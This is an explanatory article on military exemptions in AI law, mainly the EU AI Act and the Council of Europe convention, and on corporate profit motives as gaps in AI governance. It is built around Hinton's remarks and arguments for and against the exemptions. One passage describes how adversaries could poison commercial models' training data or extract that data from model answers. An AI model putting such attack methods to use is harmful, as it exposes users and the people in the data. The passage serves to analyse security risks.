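# Military exemptions and corporate profit motives as gaps in AI governance

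## What the two gaps are

AI governance consists of the laws, contracts, company policies and international agreements that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Critics see two large gaps in it. The first is the military exemption, or carve-out, a clause in many AI laws and agreements that excludes military, defence or national-security uses. The second is the profit motive of the companies that build the most capable systems. They make money by releasing products quickly, which critics think gives them too little reason to make those products safe.

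Geoffrey Hinton has made both complaints in widely quoted remarks. Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers.

Geoffrey Hinton criticised the exemption of military uses from AI regulation on 19 June 2024 at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. Asked whether politicians could handle AI's risks, he said that the countries drawing up AI regulations always include "a little clause" that leaves out military uses. He blamed defence departments, which he said would not let governments rule out lethal autonomous weapons. Such weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. His only example was European legislation, according to *Governments should force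 AI firms to run ‘lots of safety experiments’* (2024), an account of the talk by the conference's organiser, Web Summit. He repeated the point about Europe on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, in an episode that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 16 June 2025, and called the clause "crazy", according to the transcript on Metacast's *Godfather of AI*.

Geoffrey Hinton made the remark about profit on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme on 27 December 2024. Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations* quotes him as saying that "the profit motive of large companies" would not be enough to make sure they develop AI safely, and that only government regulation could force them to do more safety research. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) gives more space to his estimate, from the same day, of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads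 to human extinction within three decades.

Neither thought was new to Hinton. In Toronto he had already told the audience that only governments were powerful enough to make big companies spend heavily on safety experiments. In May 2023, days after he left Google, he said the company was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism but was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders" (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). Lawyers dispute whether company law demands that much. Hinton's standing is in computer science, and he said in 2023, "I'm not a policy guy", so his remarks are better read as a short statement of the two complaints than as evidence for them.

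Hinton's views have since moved in opposite directions. He has softened on military AI. "I think it's more complicated than I used to think," he told NBC News in an interview published in June 2026 and summarised in *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026). According to HotNews.ro's *Unul din „nașii AI” afirmă că războiul din Ucraina l-a făcut să*, he used to think that everyone should do everything possible to prevent lethal autonomous weapons, but now says that Ukraine survives because of its drones and that it is very hard to argue that a country in that position should refuse them. His change of mind concerns whether a state should build such weapons. The complaint about the exemption still stands, because a state could build them under a law that covers them.

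Hinton has hardened his position on profit. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI understand the risks and would "rather have the money". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks* pairs this with Altman's September statement that the world should trust OpenAI to act responsibly because it understands how large its responsibilities are. Hinton presented the accusation as his belief, and nobody but the three men can settle whether it is true. The argument about the profit motive doesn't depend on it, because if a company loses customers and investors whenever it slows down, its executives face the same pressure whether they are sincere or cynical.

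### How AI is governed today

Limits on AI come from four places: binding law, voluntary company commitments, procurement contracts and international agreements.

Many binding laws apply to AI without mentioning it. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay published while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, argues that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. It lists four approaches for the rest. Legislators can extend data-protection law to automated decisions, write rules for particular sectors such as self-driving vehicles or medical devices, pass one omnibus law for AI in general, as the EU did, or control the hardware, chiefly the chips. Military exemptions matter most in the omnibus approach, because a general AI law would cover weapons unless a clause excluded them, while a law on medical devices would not cover them anyway.

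Outside the EU and China, the essay found, most states had issued only non-binding guidance or done nothing, because they worried more about driving innovation elsewhere than about regulating too little. The essay also cites a problem that the technology scholar David Collingridge described half a century ago. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

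Voluntary commitments are promises that companies make without a law behind them, and their main weakness is that a company can usually rewrite its own. Two common kinds are usage policies, which set a company's terms for what customers may do with its AI, and safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which risks they test for and what they will do if those risks appear. Governments sometimes broker joint promises. In the summer of 2023, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta agreed to a set of AI safety rules with the Biden administration, Fortune (2023) reported. Google wrote in the same year that self-regulation was vital but "not enough". President Trump has since argued for letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*.

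Hinton doubts that companies want much more than this. In September 2026 he told an interviewer that they say they favour regulation, but "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it" (NDTV, *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*). Just Security had earlier suggested, less bluntly, that the largest companies ask for rules partly because they hope friendly ones will protect their position and raise their competitors' costs.

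A procurement contract is the agreement under which a government buys a system. Either side can enforce it in court, but outsiders generally can't and may never see the text. How the government may use the system depends largely on whether the contract applies the company's usage policy or replaces it with an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the customer use a model for anything the law allows. A military exemption broadens such a clause because more uses are lawful when fewer laws apply to military AI.

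International agreements range from treaties, which bind the states that join them, to declarations and recommendations, which do not. The recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted unanimously in November 2021 is not binding. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is binding and long predates AI. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military advantage (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). These duties apply to the people who fight, regardless of the software they use.

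### Three meanings of "gap"

People use the word "gap" for at least three different situations, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Military exemptions leave some AI systems outside AI law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk civilian systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to test and document them. It places no such requirements on a company that makes target-recognition software solely for an army, though humanitarian law still governs how the army uses the software.

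In other cases a rule applies but nobody outside can check or enforce it. A speaker at a panel of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy institute, said that the 2026 war with Iran involved over 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in about 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The figure is a spoken estimate, and "assistance" might mean anything from sorting images to proposing targets. Humanitarian law applied to all of those strikes, and it applies just as fully when officers use a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. But only military records could show whether an officer examined a given recommendation for an hour or for a few seconds, and armed forces keep most such records secret.

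There are also rules that somebody gains by breaking. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a month of testing before each release, and a rival is about to launch a competing product. If the developer waits, it loses customers. If it skips the tests and something goes wrong, much of the harm falls on people who didn't decide to run the risk, which economists call an externality. Just Security described companies shrinking or sidelining their safety and security teams to get products to market. It also recalled that OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and adopted a "capped-profit" structure just over three years later, to raise its spending on computing power and staff. That change broke no law, but it shows how a company's need for capital can reshape a commitment that only the company maintains.

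If a rule is missing, a legislature has to write one. If nobody can check compliance, someone needs access, perhaps through inspectors with security clearance or a duty to publish records. If breaking a rule is profitable, the penalty has to exceed the gain. A parliament that deleted its military exemption would still have to work out how to inspect classified systems, and it would not change what companies earn by being first.

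Hinton objects that the military exemption leaves rules missing, and that companies can profit from breaking the rules that do exist. Checking is a problem in both cases. In August 2026, he said that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling the public that it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). If he is right, the people who know most about a model's dangers have a reason to play them down.

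### Why the two belong together

Most specialists study military law and corporate incentives separately. One reason to study them together is that the same few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell to both the public and armed forces. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can be put to many different tasks. They are dual-use, meaning they can serve both civilian and military purposes. For example, a model that summarises a company's contracts can also summarise intercepted messages. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was using AI from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, when the United States struck Iran in early 2026, even though Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with the company. His order followed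 a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on military use.

Governments don't have an equally capable public alternative to fall back on. Just Security describes how AI development has shifted from universities to companies. Academic institutions released most machine-learning models in 2014, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for non-defence academic research into AI, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind AI laboratory alone. About 70% of new AI PhDs were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier.

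Where an AI law exempts the armed forces, the supplier's usage policy may be the only written limit that deals specifically with AI and that the armed forces did not write themselves. Its protection depends on whether the company will keep to it when a large customer objects. If the company refuses a request, no AI statute supports the refusal, and a competitor may soon accept the same terms. The two gaps are connected because the exemption increases reliance on company policy, while the profit motive is a reason to doubt that company policy is reliable enough.

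The two gaps are also connected politically, because those with the power to set limits are often those the limits would constrain. Defence departments advise governments on defence exemptions, and developers write their own safety frameworks. Rivalry between states also discourages limits in both cases. According to NDTV, Trump holds that China would take over if the United States slowed its AI development. In June 2026 he signed a memorandum to speed up the development and use of AI for military and security purposes, HotNews.ro reported. Someone who accepts the premise about China has a reason to keep both the armed forces and the companies free of AI law.

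### The four positions

Supporters of a military exemption argue that armed forces already answer to humanitarian law, depend on secrecy, and face adversaries who would ignore any civilian AI law. Critics reply that a law with this exemption fails where the stakes are highest, because it leaves out the uses most likely to kill people.

Some people argue that commercial competition rewards whoever releases first while much of the harm falls on others, so companies will spend too little on safety until someone compels them. Others argue that unsafe products lose a company customers and insurance cover and expose it to lawsuits, so a business that wants to last has its own reasons to make its products safe. Some companies also point to their legal status as public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests.

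An answer to the military question doesn't settle the commercial one. A general may want the armed forces exempt because civilian regulators should concentrate on companies, and an investor may trust market discipline for chatbots but not for missiles. People can also reject Hinton's tone without thinking AI is harmless. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs the start-up World Labs, shared a panel with him in August 2026 and objected to "fear-mongering", but Egan reported that she also said AI will harm people's work and lives if they don't use it in the right way.

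## Where AI laws and treaties exempt military use

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls the military exclusion in the European Union's AI Act the clearest example of such an exclusion. Its exact wording is narrower than the phrase "military exemption" suggests.

### What the EU's AI Act excludes

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national ...". Placing a system on the market means offering it in the EU for the first time, whether for money or free. Putting it into service means supplying it to its first user or starting to use it oneself. The preceding sentence of the provision, included in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national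 security untouched. A copy from the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX includes a further exemption for systems that have not been placed on the market or put into service in the EU, if people in the EU use their output only for the same purposes.

The EU AI Act's exemption depends on what a system is used for, regardless of who runs it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of an intelligence agency that asks a private company to run live facial recognition to gather intelligence. The company's work is exempt, just as the agency's own would be. But if an army lends its software to a humanitarian operation, even temporarily, the Act covers that use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

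The word "exclusively" keeps mixed-purpose systems inside the Act. According to the guidelines, a company that offers one facial-recognition product for both policing and national security must make it comply with the Act. Armed forces may still use such a product, and their use remains exempt, according to *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An army's use is also exempt if it adapts a civilian product for war.

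Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. Article 2(3) does not mention them. Recital 24 addresses them directly, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and does not create duties by itself.

National security is harder to define than military use. The Court of Justice defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. It does not include road safety or the running of the courts. The Act still covers ordinary policing, even when police are protecting the public from serious threats. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), a Verfassungsblog essay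 by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, explains that the Court distinguishes threats to national security, which are severe and either present or foreseeable, from threats to public security, which are general and permanent. She points out that a developer can hardly apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't yet know which threats its customers will face.

Article 2(3) also refers only to AI "systems", while the Act's exemption for scientific research covers both systems and models. The Act puts separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, so on a plain reading a frontier developer keeps those duties for a model it sells to the public in the EU, even if an army also uses it. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company trains solely for an army.

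### How the EU exclusion grew

The exclusion was originally narrower. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to exclude AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" and did not mention national security. A recital narrowed the exclusion further, to uses that fall solely under the EU's common foreign and security policy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

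Slovenia then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate legislation. Its compromise text added national security to the exclusion. It also gave two reasons for the exclusion, which lawmakers kept in Recital 24: that public international law is a better framework for military AI, and that national security is each member state's own responsibility.

ECNL objected that "military purposes" had no definition. It asked whether the exclusion would cover software that a company develops on its own initiative to sell to armies, or facial recognition on a peacekeeping mission. It proposed exempting only operations with military or defence implications that military forces carry out under the EU's foreign and security policy. It also proposed that any exemption for national security remain subject to other EU law. Seven other organisations, including Access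 Now and AlgorithmWatch, endorsed ECNL's paper, but lawmakers adopted neither change.

The exemption in the final text applies "regardless of the type of entity", which settles ECNL's question about companies. The Act still doesn't define a military purpose, so the peacekeeping question remains open. Lawmakers also added the word "defence" and replaced "developed" with the Act's own terms for selling and supplying, so the purpose for which a company sells software matters more than the purpose for which it wrote it.

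Vogiatzoglou says this wording was introduced in the final stage of the negotiations between the Commission, the European Parliament and the Council. She traces its origin to 2021, when national governments tried to put an almost identical clause into a planned law on electronic privacy. The year before, the Court of Justice had limited their freedom to invoke national security.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of simplifications adopted in July 2026, revised the Act but left the exemption in Article 2(3) unchanged. It amended two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one.

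### One system, three customers

Suppose a European company writes software for an army to find people in camera footage and compare their faces with a watch list. The company later sells the software to a border police force, and then offers it to a private security firm.

While the army is the only customer, the Act imposes no duties on the company or the army. Even without the military exemption, the company could have developed the software in a laboratory, because the Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The army will still have its own rules. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems face procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory".

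The second sale, to the border police, brings the software under the Act. Border police do law-enforcement work, which the Commission's guidelines place within the Act, and the guidelines name Frontex, the EU's border agency. The software would also count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists remote facial recognition and systems that border authorities use to detect or identify people.

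The company is now a "provider" of a high-risk system. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also meet standards for accuracy and cybersecurity. Before the sale, the company must complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets these requirements. It must then attach the CE mark and register the system. Registrations for border control go into a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

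The border police are a "deployer", an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the software, monitor how it performs and keep its logs. As a public body, they must also assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. A separate rule bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as searching for victims of certain crimes or preventing a terrorist attack.

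That ban has applied since February 2025, but most of the duties for high-risk systems haven't started. The 2026 revision postponed them for systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the company lawfully sells one unit before the new date, it can keep selling the same model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030. It is uncertain whether the earlier sale to the army would count as that first unit, because the Act did not apply to that sale.

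If the army instead gave its copy of the system to the border police, Recital 24 would make the police responsible for compliance. Under the guidelines, they should check that the system complies before using it. The police might also take on the provider's duties, because anyone who changes a system's purpose can count as its provider under the Act if the change makes the system high-risk. They would then need technical documentation that the original company never had to write.

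If a private security firm uses the system, the company's duties as provider stay the same, because remote facial recognition is high-risk whoever uses it. The security firm has fewer duties than the police. If it guards a shopping centre, it will not normally need to assess the effect on fundamental rights, which is mainly a duty of public bodies and companies that provide public services. The ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement, including work a firm does on behalf of the police. EU data-protection law would still limit what the firm could do with people's faces.

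The result could change again if the software detected people without identifying them. The border police's version would still be high-risk, but the security firm's might not be, because the border-control entry in Annex III covers only public authorities and those acting for them. If an intelligence agency hired the same firm for a national-security task, that work would be exempt altogether.

In principle, a military system loses its exemption as soon as somebody uses it for civilian purposes. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, also conclude that a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk and need a CE mark, but they doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance. Aljosa Ajanovic of EDRi, a European digital-rights group, told Besliu that a check at that stage comes too late because regulators would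 not be able to fully examine how the developer collected its data or trained the model.

Besliu found two EU-funded defence projects whose participants also develop dual-use AI. The German company Hensoldt is part of FaRADAI, an €18 million project on AI for military settings where data is scarce. Spain's Indra leads EU-GUARDIAN, a €13.5 million project to automate the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. No EU institution has the authority to track what happens to such systems after the funding ends. Hensoldt said that nobody had deployed its mission computers or military sensors for civilian purposes. Besliu's article shows that such systems could be reused without checks, but it doesn't document a company breaking the Act.

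Vogiatzoglou expects commercial pressure to limit the exemption's effect. A company that sells to both police and intelligence agencies can use the exemption only if it builds a separate version for national security, which may not be profitable. It could instead sell the compliant version to everyone. Her argument is strongest for products with a large civilian market and weaker for companies that sell mainly to armed forces, a market that is growing as European defence spending rises.

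### The Council of Europe's AI convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty requiring the states that join it to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations.

Article 3 treats national security and national defence differently. A state "is not required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, according to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024). If a state chooses not to apply the treaty to its intelligence services, they must still obey international law. Any of their work that interferes with human rights must have a legal basis and respect the essence of those rights. The human-rights treaties that bind the state may also require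 that work to be necessary and proportionate. The AI treaty still covers dual-use systems to the extent that their intended purposes go beyond national security, and it covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence entirely, so a state cannot choose whether the treaty covers its army's targeting software. The drafters copied the exclusion from the Council's founding statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. The treaty's explanatory report adds that other international law still covers AI in national defence.

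The treaty allows states to exempt national-security activities but does not stop them from applying its rules to those activities. Some descriptions omit this choice. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the clause a "blanket exemption", and a legislative proposal by the European Commission (2025) describes national-security activities as excluded. Both descriptions fit a state that uses the exemption in full.

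The clause changed during drafting, as the EU's did. Constantino and van der Linden describe a December 2023 draft that exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests, and an earlier alternative that let each state choose. The final version gives states the choice and drops the word "essential", so they have more room to rely on the exemption and don't have to argue about which interests are essential.

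The treaty also gives states discretion over private companies, except contractors acting for a public authority, which fall under the same rules as the authority. A state must address the risks from other companies, but it can either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. A government could therefore join the treaty, keep its intelligence services outside it and rely on voluntary measures for most of its AI industry.

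### Types of exemption and how common they are

An exemption can depend on a system's purpose or on who uses it, and it can be automatic or optional. The table compares the EU and Council of Europe rules with the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty that is not specific to AI and does not exclude national security.

| Type | Rule | What it leaves out | What it still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
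| Excluded by purpose | EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Systems sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes | Products sold for mixed purposes, and military systems reused for civilian or police work |
| Excluded by purpose | Council of Europe AI convention, national defence | All matters relating to national defence | No defence matters, though other international law applies |
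| Excluded by user | EU AI Act, Article 2(4) | Foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU, if they provide adequate safeguards | EU and national bodies that use the results |
| Optional for the state | Council of Europe AI convention, national security | Activities that protect national security, if the state so decides | Other uses of dual-use systems, and ordinary policing |
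| Silent | European Convention on Human Rights | No exclusion for national security | National-security activities that affect human rights |

An exclusion based on the user is easier to apply, because it is usually clear who is operating a system. An exclusion based on purpose depends on how each new owner uses the software, as in the border-police example, so somebody has to notice when the purpose changes.

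Schwab and colleagues surveyed rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil, and found that military exemptions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". They left out the United States and China because they were studying places that host no frontier developer.

Schwab and colleagues found that military exemptions recur, but not how often. They deliberately left defence and national-security rules out of their data because governments often don't publish them, and an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. Their finding supports Hinton's general complaint about military clauses, but not his claim in Toronto that governments always include one.

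The survey also suggests that a military exemption matters less where AI rules are mostly guidance, because an army gains little from being exempt from rules that aren't binding. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped are in binding law, and outside the EU none of the jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. Where the rules are mostly guidance, a legislature that removed the exemption would add few enforceable duties unless it also made the underlying rules binding.

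## The case for exempting military AI and the case against

The EU's lawmakers left military AI out of the AI Act on the grounds that defence belongs to the member states and that international law suits military AI better than a civilian AI law does. Defence writers add that civilian checks could expose secrets and that restraint by one side helps its adversaries. A further argument, specific to treaties, is that states would refuse to sign one that bound their armed forces. Critics dispute the premises of all five arguments.

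### Five arguments for exemption

The EU can make rules only on subjects that its member states have handed to it, and they have kept national security for themselves. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union calls it the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Finabel (2026), a centre for cooperation between European armies, considers the AI Act's exemption "duly justified" on this ground. Cheverton (2025), who spent fifteen years at Britain's Ministry of Defence, goes further in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank. She writes that the Act "does not, and could never, apply directly to military or defense applications". If she is right, the Act could not apply directly to military AI even without the exemption.

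The argument about authority can justify a military exemption in EU or Council of Europe rules, but not in a national law. A parliament has full authority over its own country's military, so it needs another reason to exempt the military.

Secrecy could be a reason to exempt military AI. Civilian AI laws make developers record how they built and tested a system, and they let an outsider check the record. For target-recognition software, the record would show which vehicles the software can recognise and in what weather it fails. An enemy who obtained the record would know how to hide. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and a civilian regulator may have little experience of guarding military secrets. Cheverton extends the worry to public registers of AI models. She writes that a government could easily leave its military models off such a register, but hostile actors might still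 learn something useful from the entries for the commercial models they are built on.

The law-of-war argument for exemption is that civilian law applies the wrong tests to weapons. The AI Act sorts systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A missile's guidance software is meant to do harm, so a test designed for medical devices or hiring software can't separate a lawful missile from an unlawful one. International humanitarian law can, because it restricts whom the missile may be aimed at and prohibits excessive civilian harm. Cheverton agrees that the law of armed conflict covers AI in military operations "like any other capability". She adds that outside operations, judges could still apply civilian law to questions such as contracts and liability.

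The argument about adversaries has three premises: AI gives armed forces an advantage, civilian duties would slow them down, and rivals would not accept the same duties. Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, points to Russia's war in Ukraine and to China, and concludes that "militaries in democratic states need every advantage". He writes that European states should not "hamstring" their forces' ability to adopt new technology. EU officials also worry about falling behind. According to Besliu, Commissioner Kubilius told a January 2026 summit on AI in defence that the EU was "behind on investments" compared with the United States and China.

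Greene thinks the Act will hurt military innovation even though it exempts military AI, because useful AI often starts with commercial companies and reaches armies later. His example is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a set of language models for military customers, which he thinks would probably not exist without earlier civilian work such as ChatGPT. If the Act makes civilian development in Europe slower or more expensive, armies will have fewer products to adapt. Leading AI laboratories can afford lawyers, but smaller firms may not be able to. Greene made this forecast in January 2024, before any of the Act applied.

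Cheverton describes other ways civilian rules could affect exempt users. Rules for general-purpose models could change what those models can do for every customer, including armies. Limits on police surveillance could shrink the market for surveillance technology and raise its price for armed forces. Restrictions on moving data across borders could make it harder for allies to build systems together. She concludes that the defence community "cannot afford to think itself special" and should take part in debates about civilian rules. PrimerAI, which sells AI to armed forces, sponsored her paper, though the Atlantic Council says its donors do not determine its conclusions.

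The practical argument for exempting military AI from a treaty is that a narrower treaty could attract more members and so protect more people. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and governments guard their freedom of action in defence more closely than almost anything else. If a treaty on AI covered armed forces, the strongest military powers might stay out, and then their civilian AI would not be covered either.

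The record at the United Nations is consistent with this. The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The United States introduced one, and China drafted the other with American support. Both exclude military use, according to Cheverton. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone much worse. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) explains that states can't agree even on a definition, partly because they fear that accepting one could restrict their forces on the battlefield. Still, the resolutions are not binding, and their adoption doesn't show that the same states would have rejected a text that included modest military duties.

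### Military secrets and shared models

Critics reply that the argument from secrecy assumes an army can keep its AI separate from everyone else's, which is difficult when civilians use the same general-purpose model.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) is the most detailed version of this case. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Meredith Whittaker works at the private messaging service Signal. They argue that governments worry too much about AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about how armed forces already use it. They are concerned about AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which involves finding people and objects and choosing which to attack.

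In 2024 much of their evidence on commercial models came from sales pitches. One proposal was to use pictures from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. Primer Technologies, the company behind PrimerAI, advertised a platform that automatically wrote targeting reports from public sources. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, offered US Special Operations Command what it called an "AI ammo-factory". These pitches don't prove that the military used the products, though the Pentagon has since used Anthropic's AI.

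Commercial models also have weaknesses. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text and images from the web, where an enemy can plant misleading material before training begins. Researchers call this data poisoning. Outsiders can also recover some of the training data by studying a model's answers, without seeing its code or internal settings. The data and human labour behind a model come from too many places for anyone to trace all of it and check for tampering, although military and safety-critical engineering normally requires such tracing. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, has said that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are "not recommended for operational use cases".

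Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about civilians, because personal data that companies collect to sell advertising can help an army identify people and track where they go. A model trained on such data becomes "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists". Anyone with access to the model, including a foreign army, may be able to use that link.

If they are right, keeping civilian inspectors away from military AI protects less than supporters suppose, because an enemy can study the commercial model underneath. They say it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial models and to keep personal data out of training, neither of which requires ending the exemption. Full separation would make an exemption for "exclusively" military systems easier to apply, since more systems would fit the description. They don't think separation would solve everything,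 because a model built only for an army would still make mistakes and could reveal its data through its answers.

They also describe how a rule without a military exemption can still miss military AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Almost no model at the time had used that many, so the order effectively left existing military uses unreported.

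Supporters of the exemption can reply that a weakness in a commercial model doesn't justify creating another at a regulator's office. This is a fair objection to publishing technical files, but a weaker one to inspection by people with security clearance. According to Besliu, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office keeps central oversight of AI from development through deployment. The office is part of the department it oversees, so it isn't independent, but its work shows that military AI can be checked systematically while being kept secret.

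Both sides agree that military and civilian AI are hard to separate. Cheverton calls exemptions "porous", and Greene says that separating out exclusively military systems is "easier said than done". Cheverton and Greene fear that civilian rules will affect the military, while Khlaaf and her co-authors fear that military uses will draw on civilian data. Cheverton recommends that armed forces voluntarily adopt many civilian technical standards and safety tools, arguing that this would save money and that military and civilian aircraft that use AI may have to share the same airspace.

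### Tools that move from war to policing

Critics doubt that humanitarian law, even if it is the best law for missiles, suits everything else an army does with AI. Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, made this point in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* in 2023, while governments were still negotiating both texts. They list military uses of AI that have little to do with weapons, such as software that sorts job applications, trains pilots or helps drivers find a route. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) likewise says that military applications are "much broader" than killer robots and include logistics and intelligence analysis.

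Recruitment software at a defence ministry could reject a woman for a desk job because most previous hires were men. This is plausible, since Amazon had a recruitment tool that favoured male candidates. The rules on distinction and proportionality would not help her. The AI Act's duties for hiring software would help if the employer were private, but they may not here, because it is unclear whether recruitment counts as an exclusively military purpose. She might still have a claim under discrimination or data-protection law, but she would first have to suspect that the software was at fault.

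Military tools also move into policing. Ajanovic of EDRi told Besliu that surveillance tools built to detect terrorism are routinely repurposed to monitor street activism. He said that developers of military AI design it around "treating people as potential threats", and that this design remains when the police use it. Statewatch, a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, warns that AI may give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity".

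Facial recognition technology already moves between military and civilian use. Ukraine's defence ministry used software from the American company Clearview AI to identify Russians, Fanucci and Connolly write. Besliu reports that the company is also said to work closely with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence division, used software from the firm Corsight together with Google Photos, a consumer product, to help identify possible targets.

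Fanucci and Connolly also cite Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group made for governments to use in the name of national security. Governments used it to hack the phones of journalists, lawyers and political dissidents. Pegasus shows how broadly a state can interpret a security purpose when nobody outside checks it. Pegasus isn't AI, though, and it caused harm while still in government hands.

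Supporters reply that the AI Act already applies once police use a military system. In principle, this resolves much of the objection, but not Ajanovic's complaint that checks at that stage come too late. The reply is also weaker when an agency describes its policing as national security.

### Who decides what counts as national security

The argument about authority depends on knowing what counts as national security. The EUobserver opinion piece *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'* objects that the phrase "means different things to different people". Critics fear that a government could avoid the Act by classifying border control or protest monitoring as national security.

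The EU's AI Act exempts national security but covers public security, and EU law describes the two in similar terms. Vogiatzoglou points out in her Verfassungsblog essay that one EU regulation defines a threat to public security as a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. The EU Court of Justice's definition of national security also refers to society's fundamental interests. Officials could plausibly classify the same terrorist threat as a matter of either national or public security.

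In two judgments of October 2020, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court limited how far governments can avoid EU law by citing national security. The cases concerned British, French and Belgian laws that made telephone and internet companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, or hand it to the authorities. Governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because these laws protected national security, which the treaty leaves to member states.

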